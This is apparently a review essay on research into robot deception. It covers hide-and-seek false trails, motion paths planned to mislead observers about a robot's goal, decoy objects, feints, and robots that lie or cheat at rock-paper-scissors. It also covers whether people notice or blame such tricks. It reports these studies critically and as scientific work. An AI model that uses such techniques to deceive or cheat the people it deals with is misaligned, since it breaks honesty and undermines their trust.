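It is unclear how many games were played. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but no whole number of successes out of 30 comes to 78% or 95%. They also report margins of error of 5 and 3 percentage points, while 30 runs would give about 15 and 8. Their margins would fit 240 runs, or 30 for each of the eight types of seeker. If they did 240 runs, the improvement is far too large to be chance.

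Sensors made the seekers worse at finding the hider. The experiments included false heat, sound and tracks but none of the real traces a hider would give off, so the sensors could pick up only misleading signals. If real traces had also been present, a seeker with good sensors might have noticed that the clues conflicted.

Wagner and Arkin connect the result to theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes. The questions tested something narrower, because the hider learned which signals the seeker could receive but nothing about what the seeker thought or suspected.

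They also consider an objection to their hypothesis. Camouflage works very well for animals that know nothing about their predators, so a deceiver may not need to know its mark. They reply that such cases involve tacit knowledge of the predator's senses. Experiments by Floreano and colleagues, which they cite, show how a signal can come to suit its audience without anyone planning it. When the researchers bred genetically dissimilar robots and selected them individually, the robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any signal that works can count as containing knowledge of the mark. The simulation supports the more modest claim that a robot choosing among signals does better if it knows which ones the mark can detect.

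### The trials with real robots

For the physical experiment, Wagner and Arkin used two Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam on an extendable neck. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. A passing robot usually knocked some of them over, so the fallen markers served as tracks.

Each robot first drove to each hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. On the left-hand route, the hider knocked over the blue marker eight times and the red one five times. On the centre route, it knocked over the red marker every time. It seldom knocked over any markers on the right-hand route, so a row of standing markers was a sign that it had gone right.

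To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards a hiding place it did not intend to use, knocked over the markers that went with it, and changed course after passing them. The seeker identified the fallen markers by colour and searched the place they made most likely. In the published example, only the red marker is down, and the network gives a probability of 0.94 that the hider is in the centre. Wagner and Arkin present this as the hider's expectation, but the figure matches the frequencies the seeker recorded. The hider's own records give about 0.85, which leads to the same choice.

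The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, and all five failures came from the hider's driving errors. The hider produced the wrong pattern of markers seven times. In two of these trials it tried to knock over the red marker and hit nothing, and in three it accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real position. The seeker found it in all five. In the other two, the deception still worked, by luck. In the 13 trials where the markers fell as planned, the seeker always went to the wrong place.

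The result of 15 out of 20 does not show that false tracks are better than no tracks. A seeker that ignored the markers and searched at random would miss the hider two thirds of the time, or about 13 times in 20, and would miss at least 15 times in about 30% of sets of 20 trials.

However, a hider that can't avoid knocking things over can't choose to leave no tracks. A fairer comparison would be a hider that drives straight to its hiding place and leaves tracks that show where it went, but Wagner and Arkin did not test one. They deliberately left out control conditions, arguing that in a field without established measures, beating a control might only show that the control was weak. That concern is a better reason to choose a control carefully than to omit one.

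The practice runs give a rough estimate of how often an honest hider would have escaped. If the markers fell as often as they did on the hider's practice runs, and the seeker interpreted them using its own practice runs, the seeker would have found an honest hider about 87% of the time. The hider would have escaped two or three times in 20, instead of the 15 times it escaped with false tracks. The estimate rests on ten runs per route and assumes the markers fell independently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the false tracks helped a good deal.

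Georgia Tech's 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, states that the results apply to robots interacting with people as well as with other robots, because the researchers studied deception from a general perspective. The theory may well be that general, but the trials involved no human players, and the release also quotes Wagner calling the results "a preliminary indication" that the techniques could work in a robot.

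### A mark that never suspects a trick

The seeker in these games was very easy to fool. It honestly answered questions about its own weaknesses. It learned what the markers look like after a robot has driven straight to a hiding place, then played against a robot that did something else. Wagner and Arkin also made each game separate, so that neither side could learn from earlier ones. They did not want the experiment to become a contest between learning programs.

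A seeker that did learn would change the result. Suppose it discovers that the hider always leaves a false trail in a three-corridor game. It can then rule out the corridor the trail leads to and pick one of the other two, so the hider escapes only half the time. With no trail at all, the hider would escape two thirds of the time. It can get back to two thirds by letting the trail lead to its real hiding place one time in three, because the seeker then learns nothing from the trail. False trails therefore work no better than leaving no trail when the seeker understands the hider's habits.

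*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* deals with such marks in games where each robot has private information and tries to keep its penalties low over many stages. It looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* points out that people remember earlier encounters, which is a fair objection to using the hide-and-seek method repeatedly on the same person. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the method therefore cannot deceive people at all, since someone who comes across a false trail for the first time has no earlier encounter to remember.

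In the study's own game, 60 people each watched a simulated robot approach one of two targets in 20 rounds, and moved a slider towards the target they expected it to reach. The robot had three kinds of misleading path and one direct path. For half the players it chose among them at random, and these players' errors fell in the later rounds. For the other half it became less likely to repeat the paths it had used most, and their average error stayed close to 0.5, the score of someone who never moves the slider from the middle. The robot kept this second group uncertain, but after the first round it did not reliably lead them to the wrong target. The direct path helped because people who had seen the tricks had begun to expect one, much as a hider would benefit from occasionally leaving a true trail.

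### Lies in words

Wagner later extended the approach from tracks to speech. He counts only statements as lies, so a false trail is deception but not a lie. He does not count a white lie as deception, because the liar does not benefit from it, but he counts a bluff as both a lie and deception.

He represents each kind of lie with its own outcome matrix. A bluff, for instance, belongs to a situation where one side gains what the other loses.

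The robot's choice also depends on its character. An egoistic robot uses the matrix unchanged, while an altruistic robot replaces its own outcomes with its partner's before choosing. Wagner tested both characters in the card game, in which a NAO robot told people whether they had guessed the colour of a card, running 20 rounds with each character in a cooperative and a competitive version. In the competitive version, the egoistic robot told everyone who had guessed correctly that they were wrong, and the altruistic robot told everyone who had guessed wrongly that they were right. In the cooperative version, both robots lied only about wrong guesses.

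Wagner concludes that a robot cannot tell why a person is lying when interests coincide, because egoists and altruists then tell the same lies. The robot may have to create some conflict to find out. The published scores for these rounds seem to contain a mistake. They give the altruistic robot 10 points and the person −10 in the competitive game, the reverse of what the robot's lies should have produced.

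Lying in this game took less reasoning than laying a false trail. The robot had two possible announcements with different payoffs, and no concept of a lie. It did not have to predict what anyone would believe, because the game was scored as if people believed every announcement.

When Wagner let players challenge the robot, knowing about the person it was trying to deceive became important again. The robot that knew more about how suspicious a person was did better, as the better-informed robot had in hide-and-seek.

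The robot could make false announcements because the game's rules listed them among its options. Wagner suggests that a robot could discover lying by watching someone else do it and adding false statements to its model of the game.

### Later games, and games with people

The next experiments also used robots as the targets of deception. Arkin describes two projects for the US Navy, one based on birds that mob predators and one on squirrels that mislead others about where they have stored food. In *Bio-inspired Robot Deception*, Shim reports testing the squirrel strategy in simulation and with two Pioneer robots. The robot guarding a store changed its behaviour to misdirect its competitor. Shim compared robots that deceived with robots that did not, which the marker trials had not done, and found that deception delayed the discovery of the store.

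Wagner's research page at Georgia Tech, which goes up to about 2016, lists no hide-and-seek experiment with human players. Arkin's laboratory did test deception on people, but for a different purpose. Shim and Arkin (2016) studied other-oriented deception, which was meant to benefit the elderly participants.

Another group had already built a game in which a robot deceived people to keep them playing. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (2011), a robot declared the winner of each round and secretly evened out the number of wins. It exploited the belief that a robot can perceive who won better than a person can. As in the hide-and-seek simulation, the deception depended on what its targets could detect for themselves.

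People do not stay as trusting as the robot seeker. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which players could not tell early in a game whether a robot was being honest or deceptive, but became more suspicious as the game went on.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles in hide-and-seek by having a robot search for a hider controlled by a human. The robot kept a list of strategies the hider might be following and steered the game towards places where those strategies led to different next moves, so that the hider's choice would reveal its strategy. It caught the hider sooner than a robot that explored at random or one that just chased the hider whenever it was in sight. Neither player was trying to deceive the other. The method assumes that the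 hider keeps to one goal, so a hider that made false moves at those places could probably mislead the robot, just as the Rovio misled its seeker with the markers.

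## How can a robot's movements mislead a person about its goal?

The false trails in hide-and-seek misled a seeker that arrived after the hider had gone. A robot can also mislead someone who is watching it move, because people guess where a movement is heading well before it ends. Robot designers usually try to plan legible motion, which lets an observer quickly infer the robot's actual goal. Dragan and colleagues reversed this approach to plan motion that suggests the wrong goal, and tested it on people.

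### How an observer infers a goal

Their method starts from a model of the observer. It assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and that they favour whichever goal best explains the path so far. If an arm drifts left, a bottle on the left explains the drift better than one on the right, because reaching for the right-hand bottle that way would waste effort. The model gives each possible goal G the probability

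P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

S is the robot's starting point, Q is where it is now, and C is the cost of the path between them. V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of continuing from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. P(G) is the probability the observer gave to goal G before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dragan and colleagues measured cost by adding up the square of the robot's speed over the whole movement, so in open space the lowest-cost path is a straight line at a steady speed.

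The exponents combine to give C + V(Q, G) − V(S, G), which measures how much worse this route to G is than the best one. As this value grows, G becomes less likely to be the goal.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot can go to its actual goal or to a decoy goal, which it only appears to be heading for. The observer thinks both equally likely at first, and the best path to either takes 10 units of effort. The robot has used 6 units and would need another 8 to reach the actual goal or 4.5 to reach the decoy. It has wasted 6 + 8 − 10 = 4 units if it is heading for the actual goal, but only 6 + 4.5 − 10 = 0.5 if it is heading for the decoy. This gives the goals scores of e⁻⁴, or 0.018, and e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.607. Dividing each score by their sum gives a probability of about 3% for the actual goal and 97% for the decoy.

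The 6 from the path so far counts equally against both goals, so it cancels out. In this model, the observer's guess depends on where the robot started and where it is now, not on the route between them. People turned out to take the route into account.

This kind of deception works only on an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) uses a similar model but adds a setting for how much efficiency the observer expects. An observer who expects almost random movement learns nothing from a detour, so all goals stay equally likely and the robot cannot mislead. Dividing all the costs in the example by ten has a similar effect, lowering the decoy's probability from 97% to about 59%.

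### Exaggeration, switching and ambiguity

With this model, a robot can look for the path that keeps the probability of its actual goal as low as possible from start to finish:

minimise ∫ P(actual goal | path up to time t) dt

Dragan and colleagues' program starts with a straight path to the robot's actual goal and bends it little by little, keeping each change that improves the score. The path must still avoid obstacles and end at that goal.

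To see how people would do the same task, the researchers asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw paths for a disc on a screen. All seven first drew the path they would normally expect, which was a straight line every time. This supports the assumption about efficiency. They then drew deceptive paths in 11 layouts. Most of the volunteers' drawings followed one of a few strategies, and the researchers wrote an objective for each main strategy.

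In 67% of cases, the volunteers exaggerated the motion towards a decoy. The matching objective is to maximise the decoy's probability:

maximise ∫ P(decoy | path up to time t) dt

With only two goals, maximising the probability of the decoy is the same as minimising the probability of the actual goal, since the two add up to 1. The resulting path swings out beyond the straight line to the decoy, because moving to the far side of that line makes the actual goal harder to reach relative to the decoy. Another 7% of drawings went straight to the decoy without exaggerating and then turned to the actual goal.

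In 14% of cases, the path switched between suggesting one goal and suggesting the other. If σ(t) is the goal the robot should suggest at time t, the objective becomes

maximise ∫ P(σ(t) | path up to time t) dt

In the version the researchers tested, the disc seems to head for the decoy during the first and third quarters of the movement and for the actual goal during the second and fourth.

About 5% of drawings kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. The objective here is to keep the probabilities of the two goals close together:

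minimise ∫ | P(actual goal | path up to time t) − P(other goal | path up to time t) | dt

When both goals are equally easy to reach from the start, the robot hides its goal by staying at points from which they remain equally easy to reach. It heads for the space between them and turns toward its goal at the end.

These percentages are weak evidence of how common each strategy is, because they come from only six people, who often changed strategy between layouts to try something new. The animator preferred a form of exaggeration, reasoning that the observer would believe in the wrong goal for longer and with more confidence. When six other people reached for real objects while a motion-capture system recorded their arms, three exaggerated. One of the other three moved directly towards the decoy, and pointed out that in a game an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspicious.

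The volunteers also thought about timing, which the program did not plan. Most wanted the disc to dart to the actual goal at the end, before anyone could react. Some suggested that moving slowly would make the robot look unsure where it was going.

### Which paths fooled people?

An online experiment with usable data from 234 participants compared the program's exaggerated path with the animator's main path, a typical volunteer's path and a straight one. Each person watched one clip that stopped near the beginning, middle or end of the movement, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight path at every point except near the end of the program's path, where 65% of viewers named the correct goal. The program produces smooth curves, so its disc had to start turning back early.

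The volunteer's path worked best near the end. It stayed around the decoy, and viewers described it as "hovering." The animator's path was less convincing at the beginning. The disc moved sideways to line up with the decoy, and some viewers thought it was veering back the other way. Dragan and colleagues describe the program as almost equivalent to the animator, but their equivalence test fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

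The next experiment compared the three strategies at six points along the path, with usable data from 313 participants. Exaggeration fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were significant. The model predicts that exaggeration will be the most deceptive, because it lowers the probability of the actual goal throughout the movement. People who see an ambiguous path should have to guess, so about half of them should be right.

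The viewers' comments show where the model falls short. Many people who watched the ambiguous path were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. Some viewers of the switching path judged the goal by the disc's last movement, and others by the side where it had spent more time. The model assumes that people judge only by the disc's current position, which neither group did.

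Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, also found exaggeration more effective than ambiguity, using a simulated team that split evenly between two of three possible destinations. After watching part of the team's paths, 317 people named the two destinations, and the researchers scored them on accuracy and on being confident only when right. Both deceptive strategies lowered the scores, mainly before step 16 of 20, and exaggeration lowered them more.

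Chen and colleagues found that people also favour nearby goals. Viewers did better when the team went honestly to the nearer pair of destinations than to the farther pair. The same happened when another 315 people saw mirror images of the paths, so a preference for one side of the screen cannot explain it. In the observer model, a preference for nearby goals would mean that P(G) is larger for them, and a robot could exploit this by choosing a nearby decoy. Chen and colleagues also note that viewers may have done worse on the farther pair because those paths happened to stay ambiguous for longer.

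To test the method on something more complicated than a disc, Dragan and colleagues applied it to a robot arm with seven joints. Each of 120 people recruited online judged the arm's goal at one of three points along either a deceptive or a direct reach for one of two bottles. The deceptive reach misled far more people. Several explained that the first movement would have been inefficient if the arm were going for the other bottle, which is how people reason in the model.

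When the arm later swung back, some viewers explained that away too, saying, for instance, that it was positioning its hand for the bottle they had already chosen. Others guessed correctly from the start, but their reasoning relied on mistaken ideas about how the arm's joints worked. People who know little about a robot's mechanics may therefore be easier to mislead in some cases and harder in others, because they don't reliably know what an efficient movement would look like.

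### Obstacles and extra goals

Bending a straight path a little at a time can leave a planner stuck with a mediocre detour, because a much better one on the other side of an obstacle would require a large change. Savas and colleagues avoid this by dividing the area into cells and calculating the best path over the whole grid. For exaggeration, each step costs the robot

1 + P(actual goal) − P(most believable decoy)

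At the point in the worked example above, the penalty for a step would be 1 + 0.03 − 0.97 = 0.06. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be 1.94. The robot can also benefit from different decoys at different points, whereas Dragan and colleagues' method commits it to one.

In a grid with obstacles and two goals far apart, Savas and colleagues compared the two methods with the shortest path and a simple rule that sends the robot to the decoy and then to the actual goal. Each of 320 people saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one path and guessed the robot's goal. The new method produced wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the older method. The simple rule also misled people significantly more often than the older method. Both the new method and the simple rule misled people until about halfway, while the older method's path revealed the goal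 after the first quarter. The exact significance levels are uncertain because the printed test statistics fit 240 participants and three methods, rather than the 320 and four described.

The simple rule failed in a second grid with four possible goals, tested on 240 new participants. The rule chose the decoy closest to the actual goal, but the route to that decoy was the same as the shortest path to the actual goal. The new method misled significantly more people. It was not significantly better than the older method at producing a wrong first guess. But when participants also named a second choice, it was significantly better at keeping the actual goal out of both guesses, which matters if an opponent can guard two places at once.

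Each comparison used a single layout, and the researchers designed the first layout to show the advantage of searching the whole grid. The results show that the older method can do badly among obstacles, but not how often it would in ordinary rooms.

Better deception can also require a much longer journey. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* tested an ambiguous strategy and an irrational one, in which the robot makes moves that suit none of its possible goals. The irrational strategy was more deceptive when a computer program guessed the robot's goal, but at its strongest setting it sometimes took more than four times as many steps as the direct route. The ambiguous paths were shorter. For a delivery robot, that much extra travel may well outweigh the benefit of hiding its destination.

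### Decoy objects and feints

A robot can also choose its actions by predicting what the person will see. In *Manipulating Mental States through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2012), a robot and a person played a game in which each had a toy football and a cylinder. The robot placed one object in its goal area, and the person then placed one in theirs. The person won if the objects matched. Screens hid the goal areas, but the person could see the robot as it crossed from one side to the other.

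The researchers gave the robot goals for the person's beliefs as well as for the objects. In one version, the robot had to get the cylinder to the goal area without the person seeing it carry the cylinder, and the person had to see it carrying the football. The robot planned by running a fast simulation of its own body and the person's line of sight, trying different actions in turn. It rejected any plan in which the cylinder came into view. The successful plan was to carry the cylinder behind its back and the football in the open.

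In an online study, 113 people watched videos filmed from the player's position and chose which object to play. When the robot carried the decoy football, 31 of 41 viewers chose the football and would have lost. When it hid the cylinder but carried no decoy, the 37 viewers split almost evenly between the football, the cylinder and no preference. When it carried the cylinder openly, 31 of 35 chose correctly. Suggesting a false goal therefore worked better than just hiding the true one, as with the paths of the disc.

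Viewers in the first two groups then saw the same scene from an angle that revealed the robot's hidden hand. Of the 41 who had seen the decoy, only 18 now chose the cylinder. Eleven of them mentioned that the robot had been hiding it or otherwise showed that they understood the trick. Three other viewers thought the robot was so tricky that they still did not choose the cylinder.

Of the same 41 people, 10 said they would want the robot on their own team in a future game before they learned of the trick, and 26 said so afterwards. They also rated the robot as better at the game and more aware of their presence. This is not good evidence that they trusted it more, because a skilful deceiver is a useful teammate when it deceives the other side.

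Games with a robot in the same room come closer to testing real feints, because people have to act on their guesses. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people defend four towers against a mobile robot that tried to knock one down. The robot normally aimed for the tower that was closest to it and farthest from the player. It decided when to deceive by calculating interdependence and correspondence from outcome matrices, much as Wagner and Arkin had proposed. The researchers compared two deceptive behaviours with ordinary play. When the robot used deception, most players recognised this ability in a questionnaire afterwards, and players reported having more fun.

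*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* reports an experiment in which a robot arm based its feints on the position of a person's hand. The robot held a model cone on a 55 cm rod, so a small turn of its wrist moved the cone a long way. It tracked the person's hand and predicted the hand's position 0.15 seconds ahead. In one of its five tricks, the robot kept moving the cone around a circle to the side opposite the hand. This led people to chase the cone around the circle, although reaching straight across would have worked better.

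The researchers analysed data from 90 people, each of whom received the cone once with the tricks and once without. Nobody had told them to expect deception. They rated the handover with tricks as more deceptive, more enjoyable and more engaging, but they also rated the robot as less safe and, on most measures, less trustworthy. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a short routine and one four times as long. The researchers did not ask people to guess where the cone would go next, so the study does not show how often the tricks fooled them.

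More recent work has concentrated on making robots' intentions clear. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, asked 210 people to predict a four-legged robot's next action from videos, including some in which its movement, lights, text or sounds gave conflicting signals. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) produces a single path that is clear to some observers and misleading to others, but its results come from simulated observers.

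### Do people adapt when they expect a trick?

A warning alone seems to help people very little. Chen and colleagues told half of their participants that the team's paths might be meant to deceive them, and this had no consistent effect on the scores. People who are warned have a reason to doubt what they see, but they still have to work out which goal is real.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* reports a study in which all 69 participants knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were little better than chance. Early on, even honest paths counted as deceptive by the study's measure. The researchers attributed this to suspicion, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison. The measure may also be partly responsible for the result. It subtracts the probability people gave to the true destination from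 the highest probability they gave to any false one. When people are guessing among several destinations, they will often give a false one a higher probability than the true one by chance.

People learn more when they see how each movement ends. Dragan and colleagues tested this with 51 participants whose data were usable. Each participant watched the disc in six rounds with different layouts. In each round, the disc stopped halfway, the participant guessed its goal, and the disc then completed its path. One group always saw exaggerated paths, another always saw ambiguous ones, and a third saw a mixture of deceptive and honest motion.

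A simple game shows why a robot might mix lies with honest movements. In each round, the robot either lies by exaggerating towards the decoy or tells the truth by moving legibly towards its actual goal. Both movements swing clearly towards one goal, so the person cannot tell them apart halfway through. The person can trust the movement and name the goal it suggests, or distrust it and name the other. A correct guess gives the person 1 point and takes 1 from the robot, and a wrong guess does the reverse. The table lists the person's points first and the robot's second.

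| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Person distrusts | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let q be the probability that the robot lies. A person who trusts it can expect (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q points, and a person who distrusts it can expect 2q − 1. If the robot lies 70% of the time, always distrusting it earns an average of 0.4 points and gives the right answer in 70% of rounds. If it lies 30% of the time, always trusting it does equally well. The person can exploit any value of q except 0.5, where both strategies earn an average of zero. The robot should therefore lie in half the rounds, in an order the person cannot predict. The same principle applies when there are three corridors, where the robot should leave a true trail one time in three.

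In the first round, the exaggerated path fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. The exaggerated path then became less effective as people realised that the disc always ended up at the other goal. By the sixth round, it fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous path. Over all six rounds, however, the two paths did not differ significantly.

Mixing lies with honest movements fooled people significantly more often than either of the other strategies. The robot lied in the first round, when nobody had a reason to expect it, and then chose at random whether to lie. It lied in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and moved honestly in rounds 3 and 5. People made more mistakes when it lied than when it was honest, so they were still mostly believing what the movement suggested. In the last round, an exaggerated path still fooled many of them, though it had lost much of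 its effect on the group that had seen only exaggerated paths.

Against a person who plays perfectly, the mixture and the ambiguous strategy should each succeed half the time. The mixture did better because people kept trusting the robot, and because it happened to lie in four of the six rounds, so someone who believed every movement would have been wrong two thirds of the time. The experiment had only about 17 people per group and used a single sequence of lies, so it can't show how large the advantage would usually be. The layouts also changed from round to round, and some may have been harder to judge than others.

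People's errors also fell in the 20-round experiment in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* when the robot chose its paths at random. Most of those paths were misleading, which gave people good reason to start distrusting the robot. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds, people would trust the mixed signals only half the time, and mixing signals would then work no better than staying ambiguous.

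## Do people notice that a robot is deceiving them, and do they think it is intentional?

A person may believe a robot's feint, later realise that the belief was false, and then decide that the robot meant to mislead, but none of these steps guarantees the next. Someone can follow a false trail and never find out, or find out and blame a faulty sensor. A person can also catch a robot cheating without having believed anything false, if the robot cheats in plain view.

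Most of the motion experiments tested only whether people formed a false belief. To learn whether people noticed a deception, researchers ask afterwards whether anything seemed odd, or record what people say to the robot during a game. They also look for intention attribution, a person's judgment that the robot acted on purpose rather than through error or mechanical need. Some ask about it directly, and others infer it from how people describe the robot's actions.

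### Deceptions that go unnoticed

People are unlikely to notice a deception if they can't check the facts for themselves. The robot referee in *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, by Esposito and colleagues, relied on this to secretly even out wins among 24 university students playing whack-a-mole. In one dishonest mode, the robot considered everyone who had responded within half a second and named the player who had lost most often as the winner. Another mode widened the window to a full second. A player busy with the game could hardly tell who had been a few tenths of a second faster.

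The students struggled to tell the honest mode from the dishonest ones. Those who went from honest to dishonest refereeing became more suspicious, while those who went the other way showed no comparable change. Esposito and colleagues suggest that people may be sensitive to signs that deception has increased, but not that it has decreased. Alternatively, students who began with the dishonest referee may have taken its decisions as normal. The pattern is uncertain because there were only 24 players, divided between different orders.

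After the dishonest mode, the more suspicious students also agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning, so they did not necessarily suspect a trick. When the researchers explained what the robot had been doing, some players approved of it, and others lost interest because they thought it was unfair. Players were more accepting of lies from this robot than from robots in general.

### When does a surprise look like a trick?

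Terada and Ito (2011), in *HAI for Deceiving People* (HAI stands for human–agent interaction), offer a theory of why the same event can look like a fault to one person and a deception to another. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour. People usually take the design stance toward a machine, expecting it to follow fixed rules that serve the purpose it was made for. They take the intentional stance toward other people, which explains behaviour by what someone wants and believes.

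Terada and Ito conclude that people who feel deceived by a robot must have attributed an intention to it. When people are surprised by something's behavior, their explanation of that behavior has failed. If they were explaining it by how a machine is designed to work (the design stance), either they were wrong about the rule it follows or the machine has broken down. If they were explaining it by what the other party wants (the intentional stance), they may have been wrong about what it wanted. Terada and Ito give the example of a buyer who pays for goods that never arrive. A failure in the payment or delivery system would explain this, and so would fraud, but only fraud requires someone who intended to mislead the buyer.

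In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, Terada and Ito (2011) tested whether a robot could make people feel outwitted by having them play Darumasan ga Koronda with it. In this Japanese children's game, one player faces away and chants a phrase while the others creep closer, then turns round to catch anyone still moving. The robot at first seemed unintelligent and able to chant and move only slowly, then suddenly sped up. Esposito and colleagues, who review a 2010 report of this work, say there were 20 participants. The change of speed made people feel more outwitted, and they found the robot's motion less predictable.

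The result fits the theory, but feeling outwitted is weaker evidence that people attributed intentions to the robot than Terada and Ito suggest. People rated the statement "You were outwitted by the robot", and a player who lost because a machine sped up might agree without thinking the machine had planned it. And a player who did feel deceived might blame whoever programmed the robot.

In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues compared two ways of cheating by having people play rock-paper-scissors with a humanoid robot called Nico. Esposito and colleagues report that 73 university students took part. Nico played fairly with one group. With another, it sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost. With the rest, it sometimes changed its hand to the winning gesture after seeing the player's, then announced a win. The game lasted 20 rounds, and the false announcements came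 in three of them, according to Hart's teaching slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*.

The researchers asked the students whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual. Students who had heard the false announcements tended to describe a mistake, such as a classification error or a programming flaw. Those who had seen the hand change typically called it cheating, and thought Nico wanted to win and had planned how to do it. They also used more active verbs for the robot's actions, which the researchers took as a sign that they credited it with a will of its own. Terada and Ito report that students in both cheating groups, including the one that heard false announcements, attributed mental states to the robot more than students in the fair group did.

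The students could see both hands, so probably few of them believed the false announcements. The experiment therefore shows how people explain a robot's misconduct, not whether it fools them. The evidence from verbs also calls for some caution, because "it changed its hand" is a natural way to describe the movement whether or not the robot meant it.

Students need not have been equally suspicious of both kinds of cheating, even though both always favoured the robot. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a player starts out thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance that the robot is a cheat, and a 19 in 20 chance that anything odd it does is a fault. A faulty robot that misjudged a round it had lost would call it a tie about as often as a win, whereas a cheat would always call it a win. Each false win therefore doubles the odds that the robot is a cheat. After three false wins the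 odds are 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%, so a fault is still the more likely explanation. Cheating becomes more likely only after five.

A wrong announcement is easy to excuse because most people have used a machine that misheard or misread something. It is much harder to think of a fault that would make a robot switch to the winning gesture at the right moment. If a cheating robot is 100 times as likely as a faulty one to do this, a single switch raises the probability that the robot is cheating from 5% to 84%. On this account, people mistake a deception for a malfunction when they can easily imagine an innocent cause.

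People sometimes have other reasons for judging that a robot is not deceptive. Esposito and colleagues review work by Winkle and colleagues (2021) on exercise robots that claimed to have feelings or preferences. Participants who judged the robots not deceptive often said this was because the robots were machines. They may have known that the robots had no feelings, and so not been misled, or they may have thought that a machine cannot deceive.

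People do not always excuse a false statement, however. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, gave 40 students the wrong score in a scavenger hunt. The mistake cost them a $20 prize, and they had reason to be sure of their own count. Most argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% considered it at least somewhat morally accountable, but they may not all have thought it lied on purpose, since people also hold each other accountable for carelessness.

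### Do people react to the cheating or to what it costs them?

A robot that changes its hand to win at rock-paper-scissors breaks a rule and also takes a win from the player. To separate the two, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues had a robot cheat in four ways, including some that helped the player (*Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, 2015).

| How the robot cheated | Player's result before | Player's result after |
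|---|---|---|
| From losing to winning | Win | Loss |
| From losing to a tie | Win | Tie |
| From winning to a tie | Loss | Tie |
| From winning to losing | Loss | Win |

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent, something that makes things happen intentionally, if it cheated to win than if it cheated in any of three other ways. This difference appeared both during the game and afterwards. The robot broke the rules in all four versions, so rule-breaking alone does not explain the difference.

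Litoiu and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that people have a "cheating detector", an evolved tendency to notice when others exploit them and to treat those others as agents. Yasuda and colleagues point out that a negativity bias could produce the same result. People tend to attribute bad outcomes to outside causes and good ones to themselves, so a player who loses because a robot cheated may attribute the loss to the robot. Cheating to win is both the most exploitative of the four acts and the one with the worst outcome for the player, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

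Another possibility is that cheating to win is the easiest of the four to explain by a goal, because people expect players to want to win. A robot that throws away a win has no obvious motive, and one that settles for a tie when it could have chosen any gesture has only a weak one. People use the same kind of reasoning when they infer a robot's destination from an efficient path.

Yasuda and colleagues tested another explanation, that people respond to broken social norms in general. Following a norm reveals little about someone's mind. A person who puts an empty container in a bin may do so only because that is where rubbish goes, but dropping it in the street suggests something about them, such as laziness or indifference. If this is why cheating makes a robot look like an agent, breaking other norms should have the same effect.

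Eighty people, with an average age of 23, each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a NAO robot that a hidden operator controlled. The robot played normally for ten rounds. During the next ten, it did something unusual the first two times it lost, then played normally to the end. With one group of 20, it changed its hand and declared itself the winner. With a second group, it swore and conceded the round. With a third, it conceded but told the player, "you still suck at this game". With the control group, it said it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it.

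All three kinds of bad behaviour provoked more visible emotion than the stretch did. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. The researchers also measured the share of each player's words that fell in the two unusual rounds, which averaged 35% for cheating, 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 6.5% for the stretch. If people had talked equally in all 30 rounds, the share would have been 6.7%. The control group therefore spoke about as much as usual when the robot stretched, while people whose robot cheated spoke about five times as much as expected.

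Word counts varied greatly between players, and the difference between cheating and insults fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Yasuda and colleagues treat talking to the robot as a sign that people see it as an agent. A simpler reading is that cheating gave players something to dispute, while the robot that swore or insulted them had still conceded the round.

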